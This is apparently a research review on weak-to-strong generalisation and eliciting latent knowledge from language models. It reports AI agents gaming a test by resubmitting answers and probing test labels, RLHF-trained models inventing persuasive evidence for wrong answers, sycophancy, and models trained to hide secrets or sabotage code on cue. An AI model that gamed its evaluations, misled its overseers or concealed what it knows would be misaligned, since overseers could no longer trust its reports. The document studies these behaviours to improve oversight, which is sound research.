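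Fine-tuning on weak labels may move a student closer to the right answers internally, even when the answers it gives are wrong. On some of the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on correct labels. The probes were right 72% of the time on the pretrained model and 78% after fine-tuning on weak labels, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned on correct labels. The weak labels therefore made the right concept easier to read, a process that Awano and Suzuki's theorem describes for two-layer networks. However, the probe still needed correct labels to find the concept.

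### What the confidence loss added

The largest improvement on the language benchmarks came from letting the student disagree with its supervisor. Burns and colleagues replaced each weak label w with the training target

(1 − α) · w + α · s

where s is the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α rises from 0 to its maximum over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor has more influence at the start. For the largest students the maximum is 0.75.

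Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student gives it 80%, which rounds to 1. Plain training would pull the student down towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training raises the student's probability slightly instead. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, training on such mixed targets raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

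The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and its formula treats a confidently wrong student the same as a confidently right one. It also rounded the student's predictions using a cutoff that made exactly half the answers in each batch count as "yes". This suited benchmarks with equal numbers of each answer, but a developer with unanswered questions wouldn't know the right proportion. For chess, training through a series of intermediate models worked better, since each model learned from a supervisor only a little weaker than itself. The same method gave small gains on the language benchmarks in early tests and none for reward models.

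### Agents that searched for better methods

A large gap between supervisor and student has remained a problem in later work. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when both models had 7 billion parameters than when a 1.5-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one. But a stronger student could make better use of its labels, since gains were larger when a 3-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one than when a 1.5-billion-parameter model supervised a 3-billion-parameter one.

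The highest PGR reported since then came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of improving PGR on chat preferences, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings. They reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and costing about $18,000.

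One of their methods, which reaches a PGR of 0.93, starts with a CCS probe and uses the weak labels to decide which of the probe's two groups of answers is right. It then gives more weight to examples where the probe and the supervisor agree, and adjusts the student to give confident answers that don't depend on the order of the options. This is close to the optimists' view that labels mainly identify a distinction the model already makes.

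Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates which weak labels are wrong. It asks the pretrained student to compare two replies, A and B, using several prompts, and combines its preference with the weak label by Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives A an 80% chance of being better, the weak label is B, and such labels are right 70% of the time. The probability that A is better is then

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

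so the method overrules the supervisor. If the student had given A only 52%, the result would be about 32%, and the supervisor's choice would stand.

### How far the agents' results carry over

The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. One agent trained models from many random starting points, kept whichever scored best and used it to train the next generation of models. Agents also worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which developers use to choose between methods.

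Picking lucky models probably can't explain the whole improvement. If 100 equally good models had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best would score about 2.5 points above average. With a 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, that would add only about 0.13 to PGR, though repeated rounds of selection could add more.

Results on other tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the best method reached 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The code score was about twice the human-tuned baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. It relied on judgements the student made before training, which were much less accurate for code. The researchers allowed new settings for each task but no changes to the methods.

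Wen and colleagues also tried the Bayesian method on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy improved by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The pretrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels, as in the 52% case above. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences in the wrong way, since they tried only a one-token choice between A and B. Anthropic describes the method they tested as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical post, it was the one with a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the method that reached 0.97 would work on a production model.

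### Why accuracy does not fix a supervisor's value

A student copies errors that follow a pattern more readily than random ones, so the most accurate weak supervisor is not always the best choice.

Burns and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some of them, each time enough to match a weak model's accuracy. Results varied widely depending on which labels they flipped. The student often kept improving throughout training when they flipped labels at random, but it learned the errors much faster when they flipped the labels on the longest prompts.

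Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out the theory for students that learn linearly, for example by fitting a weighted sum of fixed features. In the simplest case, a supervisor's error has two parts, one that the student can represent and one that it can't. Training passes on the first and filters out the second:

supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + A

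Errors here are average squared errors, and A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels, because it cannot fully represent the truth. The student has a lower error than its supervisor when the filtered part is larger than A.

Li and Cai give an example in which the supervisor's average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. We can get these figures by setting A to 2 and splitting the supervisor's error into parts of 4 and 1. The student's error is 1 + 2 = 3 if it inherits only the 1, and 4 + 2 = 6 if it inherits only the 4, compared with the supervisor's 5. A less accurate supervisor could therefore produce a better student, if the student filters out most of that supervisor's error.

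So the best supervisor for one student may not be the best for another, and a developer can't always choose well without correct labels. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the correct labels differ, but the unlabelled data and both supervisors' outputs don't change from one situation to the other. In the first, a student trained by supervisor 1 does worse than supervisor 1, while a student trained by supervisor 2 does better than supervisor 2. In the second, the results are reversed. No method can tell the two situations apart without some information about the correct labels, however much unlabelled data it has.

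A few correct labels can be enough to choose. The number needed depends mainly on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. This helps a developer who can check a random sample of questions, but not if nobody can check any. A sample of easier questions may lead to the wrong choice if the supervisors make different errors on harder ones. The theory covers only linear learners and squared error, so it doesn't directly describe fine-tuning a whole language model.

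Agreement between supervisors is a common guide to which labels are right. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, use it to train a model that judges steps of reasoning about biology, such as whether switching off one gene affects another. They trust a step's label more if several automatic labellers agree on it and also tend to agree on similar steps. They report competitive performance with fewer labelled steps. But the labellers knew the true final answer to each question, which supervisors of a superhuman model often wouldn't. And as Li and Cai show, disagreement between supervisors can't reveal an error they all share.

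### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

A developer could avoid most wrong labels by using only questions that people can answer reliably. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, using several models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One comparison used easy questions from high school and hard ones from college. Another used easy mathematics problems that took two or three steps and hard ones that took six to eleven.

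They compared training on easy questions with training on hard ones, and measured how much of the benefit the easy questions provided:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. If the model gets 50% untrained, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones, the figure is 80%. Hase and colleagues usually found between 70% and 100%, with signs of a decline when the gap in difficulty was large enough. Training on easy questions could even work better for the same budget, because hard questions cost more to label and people make more mistakes on them.

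This measure uses the strong model's accuracy before training on labels as its baseline, while PGR uses the weak supervisor's accuracy. If the weak supervisor in the example scored 40%, PGR would be (58 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 90%, and even the untrained strong model would have a PGR of 50%. A high PGR may therefore partly reflect what the strong model could already do. Hase and colleagues argue that the untrained model is the better baseline because, in their experiments, it could be far more accurate than a trained weak model.

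Burns and colleagues found weaker transfer on chess, where they fine-tuned models on puzzles that human players find easy. The models improved on the average puzzle, but on puzzles rated above 2,000 for difficulty they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. This fits Kordi and colleagues' later finding that transfer shrinks as the difference in difficulty grows.

Another option is to transfer judgement instead of answers. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trains an evaluator on easy problems, then uses it on harder ones to pick the best of several answers or to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. This makes sense if recognising a good solution changes less with difficulty than finding one does. In a related test of the agents' methods, the code problems used to measure PGR included harder ones than those used for training, and the best method still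 recovered 0.47 of the gap.

People know the answers to all these hard questions. The studies show that a model trained on school science can often answer college science questions when its pretraining text contains many explanations of both. They provide less evidence about questions that no textbook covers.

### Capabilities hidden behind a password

When a model fails after training on weak labels, the labels may have failed to elicit its knowledge, or the model may never have had it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) removed this doubt by hiding a capability themselves. They trained models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers then tried to restore the good answers without the password.

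For tasks that require long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, which fits the earlier point that written answers carry more information than multiple-choice picks. Demonstrations on one kind of problem also restored performance on other kinds, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

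The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, as demonstrations, the password-locked models did better than Llama 7B but worse than they did with the password. Adding more of these demonstrations didn't close the gap. Reinforcement learning could still recover most of the hidden performance if the initial demonstrations were good enough and somebody could recognise good answers. The researchers warn that elicitation may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people demonstrating the task.

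These are some of the best results for the view that labels only need to select from what a model already learned, but the locked models are an easy case. Each could already write out the good answer, and fine-tuning had only recently added the lock. The Klingon model may never have learned to express what it knows in English, so there might be no finished answer to unlock. For code and mathematics, the best demonstrations also came from GPT-4, which was stronger than the models being tested.

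### How the tests differ from human supervision

Burns and colleagues point out that the pretraining text probably contains human answers to questions like those in the tests. People discuss school science on forums, for example, so the model was trained on both the facts and how people state them. Knowledge that a superhuman model worked out for itself may be harder to elicit, so the results may overstate how well weak labels would recover it.

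The researchers tested whether weak-to-strong training could work without human answers in the pretraining data by using image models that had learned from unlabelled photographs. AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, supplied the labels. One student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, which is a PGR of about 42%. Another student recovered about 58% of a smaller gap. Some recovery is therefore possible without human answers in the pretraining data, but the categories were still ones that people use and can recognise in a photograph.

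Small models also make different mistakes from people, and human errors may be much easier for a language model to predict. In the 2023 experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, but this may not hold when the supervisors are human. To test an extreme case, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, making it trivial to copy. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. If human errors are easy to predict, the results without the added answers greatly overstate how much of a strong model's knowledge human labels would recover.

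A small model is a worse supervisor than a person in other ways. People can refuse to label a question they don't understand, spend longer on it, or ask another model to criticise the answer. Most of these experiments allow none of these options, so they underestimate how well a developer could do by using them well. It is hard to say how much these options offset the problem of predictable errors, because people can also be confident when they are wrong.

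Finally, all these tests need an answer key, which lets researchers choose methods and settings by how well they score. Burns and colleagues checked their results against correct answers many times while developing their methods, although they held back their largest model and about half the language benchmarks. The agents relied on correct answers much more heavily. A developer couldn't choose a method this way for questions that nobody can answer, so the results are too optimistic in this respect as well.

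The answer key also sets the ceiling, which can distort PGR in either direction. The ceiling is meant to represent what the strong model knows, but training on correct labels may not bring out all of it. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained a password-locked model to explain mistakes in code, even training on reference explanations left it performing well below its level with the password. If the ceiling in a weak-to-strong experiment is too low in the same way, PGR overstates how much of the strong model's knowledge the weak labels recovered. Correct labels can also teach the model things it didn't know, which raises the ceiling above its existing knowledge and makes PGR understate how much the weak labels elicited.

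## Evidence on answers where labeller and model disagree

Weak-to-strong experiments measure a model's average accuracy, which can't show whether the model is a direct translator or a human simulator. Suppose a labeller gets 40 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong. A human simulator copies her answers, so it is right 96% of the time. A direct translator with imperfect knowledge might also make 40 mistakes, scattered at random, and get the same score. But on the 40 questions the labeller gets wrong, the translator would be right about 38 times, while the simulator would be wrong every time.

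A useful test therefore needs questions that the model can answer and the labeller can't, but whose answers the researcher knows. Researchers usually arrange this by restricting what the labeller may check or by training a model to give known wrong answers.

### Christiano's proposed experiment

Christiano described a test of the first kind in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). Developers take a model that predicts both English and French text and fine-tune it to answer questions in English about French sentences, using labellers who don't speak French. The labellers can check grammar in a textbook and word meanings in a dictionary, but not tone, such as whether the writer is angry or sad.

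| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | Tested |

Bilingual speakers then grade the answers about tone. Questions about tone may be harder than questions about grammar, so Christiano suggested comparing the model with one trained on accurate answers about tone. If that second model got 85% right, a score of 83% from the model without that training would be a clear success, and 60% would not.

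Christiano guessed that training on grammar and definitions alone would fail, which is why the table has a middle row. A labeller who doesn't know French can still see that "this word suggests the author is sad" is the right kind of answer and that a dictionary definition isn't. Rewarding plausible answers rules out models that give the wrong kind of answer, leaving those that describe tone accurately and those that make up convincing answers. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

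He wanted only three to five categories, although models usually generalise better from many. The case he cared about may have only a few: questions people can answer quickly, questions that take careful thought, questions that need very thorough analysis, and questions people never get right, which are the only ones without labels.

Christiano didn't expect models like GPT-3 to learn the instrumental policy, so a failure would probably reflect a more ordinary problem with generalisation. A success would leave the instrumental policy as the main reason for pessimism. He also worried that French was too easy a test, because pretraining text contains honest answers to questions about French but not convincing bluffs.

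### Quirky models

Labellers who know nothing about tone make no consistent mistake for a model to copy. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make specific mistakes. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic error when it contains the name Bob. In the addition set, the error raises the first digit of the sum by one, so the model marks 25 + 31 = 66 as correct when the prompt contains Bob.

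The researchers trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. During training, the correct answer and the model's output were the same, so a probe could have learned to predict either one. The two differed when Bob was in the prompt.

Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best type of probe averaged 0.79, compared with 0.53 for probes trained on Bob's labels and 0.87 for probes trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. It recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores, and 89% when only the name changed and the questions got no harder.

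So the models still represented many right answers while giving wrong ones, and labels on easy questions were enough to find them. However, the best probe recovered 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on science questions. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on its training distribution as at the best layer. Choosing the layer this way requires no labels on hard questions.

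They also trained a detector on Alice's easy questions to flag unusual internal activity. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. A developer could use such a detector to decide which answers to distrust, even without knowing the right ones.

Correct answers are probably easier to extract from quirky models than from ordinary ones, because fine-tuning also trained them on Alice's correct answers. Researchers still use quirky models as a benchmark. *MechELK* (2026), for example, uses them to test a method based on interpretability tools. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model has learned, instead of attaching an external probe.

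### Tampered measurements

The quirky models' errors depend on a name in the prompt. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) instead studies errors caused by misleading evidence, as in the guarded vault. One of its four datasets consists of short computer programs in which a robber and a protector act on a virtual vault. Three measurements then check for a diamond's shine, its hardness and its name. In one program the robber takes the diamond but fools the hardness check by leaving an equally hard rock, and other changes to the code fool the other two checks.

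The training set has 5,000 programs simple enough to rule out tampering, so their measurements can serve as correct labels. The measurements for another 20,000 programs may be wrong. In a tenth of these, tampering makes every measurement indicate that the diamond is present when it is gone. A model that only predicted the measurements would be right about the diamond in roughly 90% of the 20,000 programs but would miss every case of this tampering. Roger and colleagues therefore scored each technique only on whether it could tell these cases from ones where the diamond was safe.

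Their most reliable technique used failed attempts at tampering. If the hardness check indicates a diamond and the shine check doesn't, somebody has probably faked the hardness result but not the shine result. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish such cases from the trusted ones, hoping it would also detect successful tampering.

On the vault programs, this probe and three other techniques beat the simple baselines. The paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a model trained on correct labels. On stories about an AI that may fake its profits, the tampering probe did best but was far from perfect, and some simple probes ranked faked successes above real ones. In the most realistic dataset, the task is to judge whether a function that passed its tests is correct. For example, a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and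 2 + 2. No technique there closed much of the gap to training on correct labels, and even that training gave poor results.

### Training that raised approval of wrong answers

In these experiments researchers created the errors directly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would produce misleading answers without anyone intending it. They trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about a long story, with an argument for each answer, and to write programs. For the story questions, they tried one reward model trained on judgements of such arguments and another trained on general chat preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people who checked programs in a pilot mostly wrote a few simple tests.

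They then paid 35 people to judge each story answer in three minutes and 10 students to judge each program in ten minutes. The models' accuracy barely changed, but people approved the models' answers more often.

| Task | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, chat-preference reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
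| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After training, the models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. They also wrote less readable programs, and some incorrect programs passed every test the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

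These results are weaker evidence than they seem that models learn to satisfy the labeller at the expense of the truth. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. The reward models for the story questions never received the story. The model in training received only the first few hundred tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000, which left 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the model learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

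Chandna and colleagues then repeated the chat-preference experiment with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or retrain on the programming task. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on that task. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defended the setup as realistic, arguing that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and busy people don't check long articles.

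I think the critics are right about the story task. A model that has seen a tenth of a story usually doesn't know the answer, so the experiment can't show that training made it hide something it knew. The programming result is better evidence that feedback can raise approval without improving the work, though a small model may not know that its program is wrong either.

### Belief, approval or missing knowledge

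A wrong answer that a labeller likes has at least three possible explanations. The model may be imitating what the labeller believes, it may be seeking her approval, or it may not know the answer. Suppose the labellers in training all thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, and the model now says "Sydney" when asked. Two further tests help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | A user says she thinks it's Canberra | The model predicts a news report from the capital |
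|---|---|---|
| Imitates the labellers' belief | Still answers "Sydney" | Expects Canberra |
| Seeks approval | Switches to "Canberra" | Expects Canberra |
| Lacks the knowledge | May defer to the user | Expects Sydney |

Imitating labellers and optimizing for their approval also lead to different answers when labellers like to hear something they don't believe, or when an argument could change their minds. A model optimized for approval may produce made-up statistics that persuade the labeller of something she wouldn't have concluded herself.

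Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the best-known form of approval-seeking. Mallen and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Mrinank Sharma and others that AI assistants tend to agree with users' misconceptions, and think the likely cause is too much reliance on human feedback. Wen and colleagues add that people sometimes approve flawed answers because the answers are sycophantic. They also point out that Sharma's main experiments used natural prompts, but that in the part with human judges, the model was explicitly told to deceive them. That part therefore shows that a model can mislead people when told to, but is not evidence that feedback taught it to do so.

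More recent tests first establish what the model believes. Anthropic has used scenarios from MASK, a 2025 benchmark that separates honesty (saying what you believe) from accuracy (believing what is true). The model answers a factual question in a neutral setting, then answers it again under pressure, for example while managing a family's public image. If the answers contradict each other, the second is less likely to be due to lack of knowledge.

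A model can honestly change its answer, though. Suppose a model gives answer A a 55% chance of being right and B 45%, and a user who is right 80% of the time says B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B is then about 77%, so the model should switch. If it had started at 95% for A, the probability of B would be only 17%, and switching would look like sycophancy. A test that counts every change as sycophancy will therefore penalize models for being uncertain. Checking how confident the model was before the user answered would help distinguish the two cases.

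### Models with planted secrets

Researchers can be more confident that a model has learned a fact if they trained it in themselves. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they know it. One type gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) but says it has no information about the user's gender. Nothing in its training data states the gender, so the model had to infer it from 500 example answers. A second type gives hints about a secret word, and a third follows an encoded instruction that it won't reveal. Separate tests confirmed that the models used the hidden information.

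A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret. Direct questions mostly produced denials. With indirect questioning, such as having the model continue a statement that had begun to reveal the secret, the auditor succeeded over 90% of the time on gender and the encoded instruction. Indirect questioning worked much less well on the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed.

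The auditor also received readouts of the model's internal state, such as the words a middle layer made most likely. These usually improved its guesses, but less than indirect questioning did. A model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so the readouts may not show it. They were more useful when the model was doing a task that required the secret.

Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor a good deal of help by telling it what kind of secret to look for and, for gender, giving it only two options. In an earlier draft, the internal readouts of the secret-word model also looked unrealistically good. The researchers had fine-tuned that model only on data about the secret, which biased its activations towards the secret all the time. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

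In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared techniques on a wider range of models that say things they believe to be false. Fine-tuning on general examples of not deceiving people worked best, along with prompts that encourage honesty.

### Knowledge that developers trained models to withhold

Chinese developers train their models to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, which gives researchers a test case they did not have to create. The answers that score well in this training contradict what the models learned from pretraining text. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses 90 questions on such topics, with more than 1,500 facts supplied by an uncensored model and checked by a second model. The censored models often gave false answers but occasionally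 gave true ones, which suggests that they still had the knowledge.

The researchers fine-tuned two models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics. Across ten answers to each question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the facts before fine-tuning and 73% after. None of these facts were in the new data, so they must have come from the model. This result fits the optimistic view of generalisation, because labels on unrelated subjects brought out knowledge that earlier training had suppressed.

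It is less clear that the labels selected honesty. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples also made answers more truthful, perhaps because any further training weakens the censorship. In a related experiment, *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* trained a model on true or false conclusions about whether a man or a woman had written a text, then tested it on the same censorship questions and several other measures, including sycophancy. The training changed the model's behaviour in the same way whether the conclusions were true or false.

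Censored models were also good at recognising their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model its own answers as if another model had written them, it judged them nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Linear probes trained on unrelated facts did about as well for the smaller model and somewhat worse for the larger one. A developer could use either method to flag doubtful answers before anyone knows the correct answers.

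No technique removed all the falsehoods. The smaller model still didn't reveal 27% of the facts, and the experiment can't show whether it was withholding them or had never learned them.

### What artificial test models can show

When researchers plant a secret in a model, they know the right answer, so they can compare methods and reject those that miss it. A method's success is harder to interpret because, as Casademunt and colleagues point out, planted behaviour may be confined to a small part of the model and easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the method.

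Methods that work on models with deliberately planted behaviour do not always work on other models. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had detected flawed programs almost perfectly (AUROC 99.3%) when the model was deliberately trained to write them. On their own model, it did little better than guessing. One method of indirect questioning worked on two of the three kinds of planted secret but made the censored models less honest.

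Another possible explanation for the failed probe is that a model that writes a bad program by accident has no internal representation of the mistake. A model trained to sabotage code on cue, by contrast, has to represent whether the cue is present, and a probe can easily read that. Before concluding that a probe is at fault, researchers should check what they can recover when they train on correct labels, as Roger and colleagues did for each of their datasets.

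Researchers don't have to plant hidden knowledge in censored models, but people have already written about the facts these models withhold. The models learned those facts from text, and later training taught them to give different answers. They are much closer to password-locked models than to a model that has worked out something no person knows.

Christiano suggested getting closer by working outside language, for example with a model that plays StarCraft or Go and also answers questions about the game. If the model had no pretraining text about the game, it couldn't have learned honest answers by reading them. Amateurs could label the Go positions they understand, and a strong program could settle some of the others, such as whether a group of stones will survive. That would test the model on knowledge it had gained from play, but only on questions that players already know how to ask.

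## Whether a model's knowledge can be stated in human terms

A model that learned Go from play alone might choose excellent moves without representing anything that corresponds to a group of stones. To answer a player's question about a group, it would first have to work out which of its calculations are relevant. Optimists and pessimists about labels mostly assume that a correct translation from the model's concepts to ours exists for training to find. This assumption is least safe when there is a world-model mismatch, where the model represents the world in concepts that do not correspond to human ones.

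### Two models of the same world

Christiano gave the problem a formal description in 2021. A person has a set S of possible histories of the world, such as all the ways that furniture and animals might move around a room. P states how likely she thinks each history is, and O(s) is what she would observe if history s happened, for example a video. A function called Answer takes a question q and her beliefs about S and returns a reply in ordinary language. If she watches a video ω and reasons perfectly, her reply is

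HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The AI predicts the same videos with its own histories S′, probabilities P′ and observation function O′. Its histories may contain no solid objects, only small parts that move continuously, or it may classify plants and animals differently. Answer works only on the person's histories, so the AI needs a map c from S′ to S:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

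A direct translator uses the AI's own terms to work out what is happening, translates the result into human terms, and then answers. All the difficulty is in c.

### A model with no variable for "cat"

Here is a small invented case. A model divides everything that can happen in a room into five states, and from the state it predicts the video perfectly. It has no variable for "cat". Somebody who searched the room would describe the states like this:

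| Model's state | What the video shows | What a search would find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A cat | A cat on the sofa |
| 2 | A cat | A cat on the floor |
| 3 | An empty room | No cat |
| 4 | A cat | No cat, but a photograph of one over the lens |
| 5 | An empty room | A cat under the sofa |

To answer "Is there a cat in the room?", c can sort the five states into "cat" and "no cat" in 2⁵ = 32 ways. If people can label only the first three states reliably, four ways remain. One is correct, another reports whatever the video shows, and each of the other two gets one of states 4 and 5 wrong. More labels on the first three states won't narrow the choice, and neither will the model's perfect predictions, because they are the same whichever translation the developer attaches. With 1,000 states, of which people could label 900, 2¹⁰⁰ translations would remain.

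Suppose the video shows a cat with a faint flicker, and the model infers from this an 80% chance of state 4 and a 10% chance each of states 1 and 2. The correct translation gives a 20% chance that there is a cat, while the translation that follows the video gives 100%.

The translation that follows the video is the human simulator in this notation. It needs only P and O, whereas the correct translation needs c, and Christiano feared that training would select the simulator because it seemed simpler. But he was not very confident in this comparison, and he suspected that a close look at how the two world models relate might show that c is simpler than it seems.

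One of his ideas was that a good translation should be continuous. If the photograph slips a little, so that its edge shows, the true situation has hardly changed. The correct translation goes from "no cat" to "no cat", but the one that follows the video jumps from "cat" to "no cat". A developer could penalise such jumps by requiring that

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′))

where t is a small change described in words, and f′ and f apply it in the model's terms and the person's terms. Christiano couldn't get this to work. Somebody has to teach the system what "the photograph slips" means among the model's states, and the obvious way to do that is to go through the video again.

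Some states may have no correct translation. If a few unusual bacteria live in Alice's lungs but will never make her ill, neither "sick" nor "not sick" is quite right. The AI would do better to describe the complication, as in the nanobot example.

### Why good predictors might share concepts

Wentworth's argument about trees is a reason to expect that c is usually simple. He calls concepts like "tree" natural abstractions, and he hypothesizes that people's everyday concepts are of this kind, so many other learners will share them.

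A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, but its temperature, pressure and composition are enough to predict nearly everything it will do to the room around it, because collisions quickly scramble the details of how individual molecules move. A learner therefore has a reason to end up using temperature, since tracking every molecule would waste effort and ignoring temperature would lead to bad predictions.

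The same reasoning helps with the cat example, where the five states looked unrelated because the example left out time. A cat under the sofa can walk out onto the floor, which a photograph can't do. A model that predicts the next minute of video therefore has to treat states 1, 2 and 5 alike in many respects, and that shared part is close to a variable for "cat". Including time also gives evidence against the translation that follows the video, because under that translation cats vanish whenever somebody removes a photograph. This evidence isn't decisive, because a reporter could invent an explanation for each disappearance, as some reporters could in the ELK contest.

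The hypothesis also doesn't imply that people already have every useful concept. Epidemics followed the same patterns when doctors blamed bad air, but doctors needed new instruments and a lot of work before they thought in terms of microbes. A model with more data than any person might find summaries that are natural in Wentworth's sense but that nobody has found yet.

### Interpretations that make the labels true

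A critique of the ELK report from a logician's point of view argues that a reporter could translate honestly and still be useless. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which specifies what its words refer to. For example, "The diamond is in the vault" is true if "diamond" refers to an egg that is in the vault. Training a reporter amounts to searching for an interpretation of the network's internal states that makes the labellers' answers true. If attaching "diamond" to the network's representation of eggs makes more of those answers true, training will favour that interpretation.

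Varied questions would expose most accidents of this kind, since eggs break and diamonds don't. The critique relies more on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true. Logicians can construct such interpretations mechanically. A reporter could likewise work out what the labeller will say and then build an interpretation of the network that makes the labeller's statements true. Its answers would be no more informative than a human simulator's. The critic admits that this sounds contrived but suspects that a reporter could learn to build interpretations without modelling the labeller explicitly.

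It is easy to prove that such interpretations exist, but they matter only if training can reach them, which depends on how much freedom the reporter has. Suppose a model describes each of 1,000 states with ten numbers, and the reporter can only take a weighted sum of those numbers, with fixed weights, and answer "cat" if the sum is positive. It can classify the states in at most about 2⁷² ways, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for an unrestricted reporter, and a modest set of well-chosen labels could rule out nearly all of them. But if the model uses 5,000 numbers per state, a weighted sum can generally match any labels on 1,000 states, including random ones. So the objection is strong against a reporter that reads a network's raw activations with no other constraint, but much weaker if Wentworth is right that a few numbers summarise what people ask about.

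The critic proposes labelling the network itself. Interpretability experts would explain what specific parts of it do, and the reporter would be trained on their explanations. The experts would also trace each concept from the point in training when it first forms, as historians can trace the name "Neptune" back to the people who gave it to the planet. This resembles annotating a network for imitative generalisation and has the same weakness, since the reporter would also learn the experts' consistent mistakes.

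### Concepts that AlphaZero taught to grandmasters

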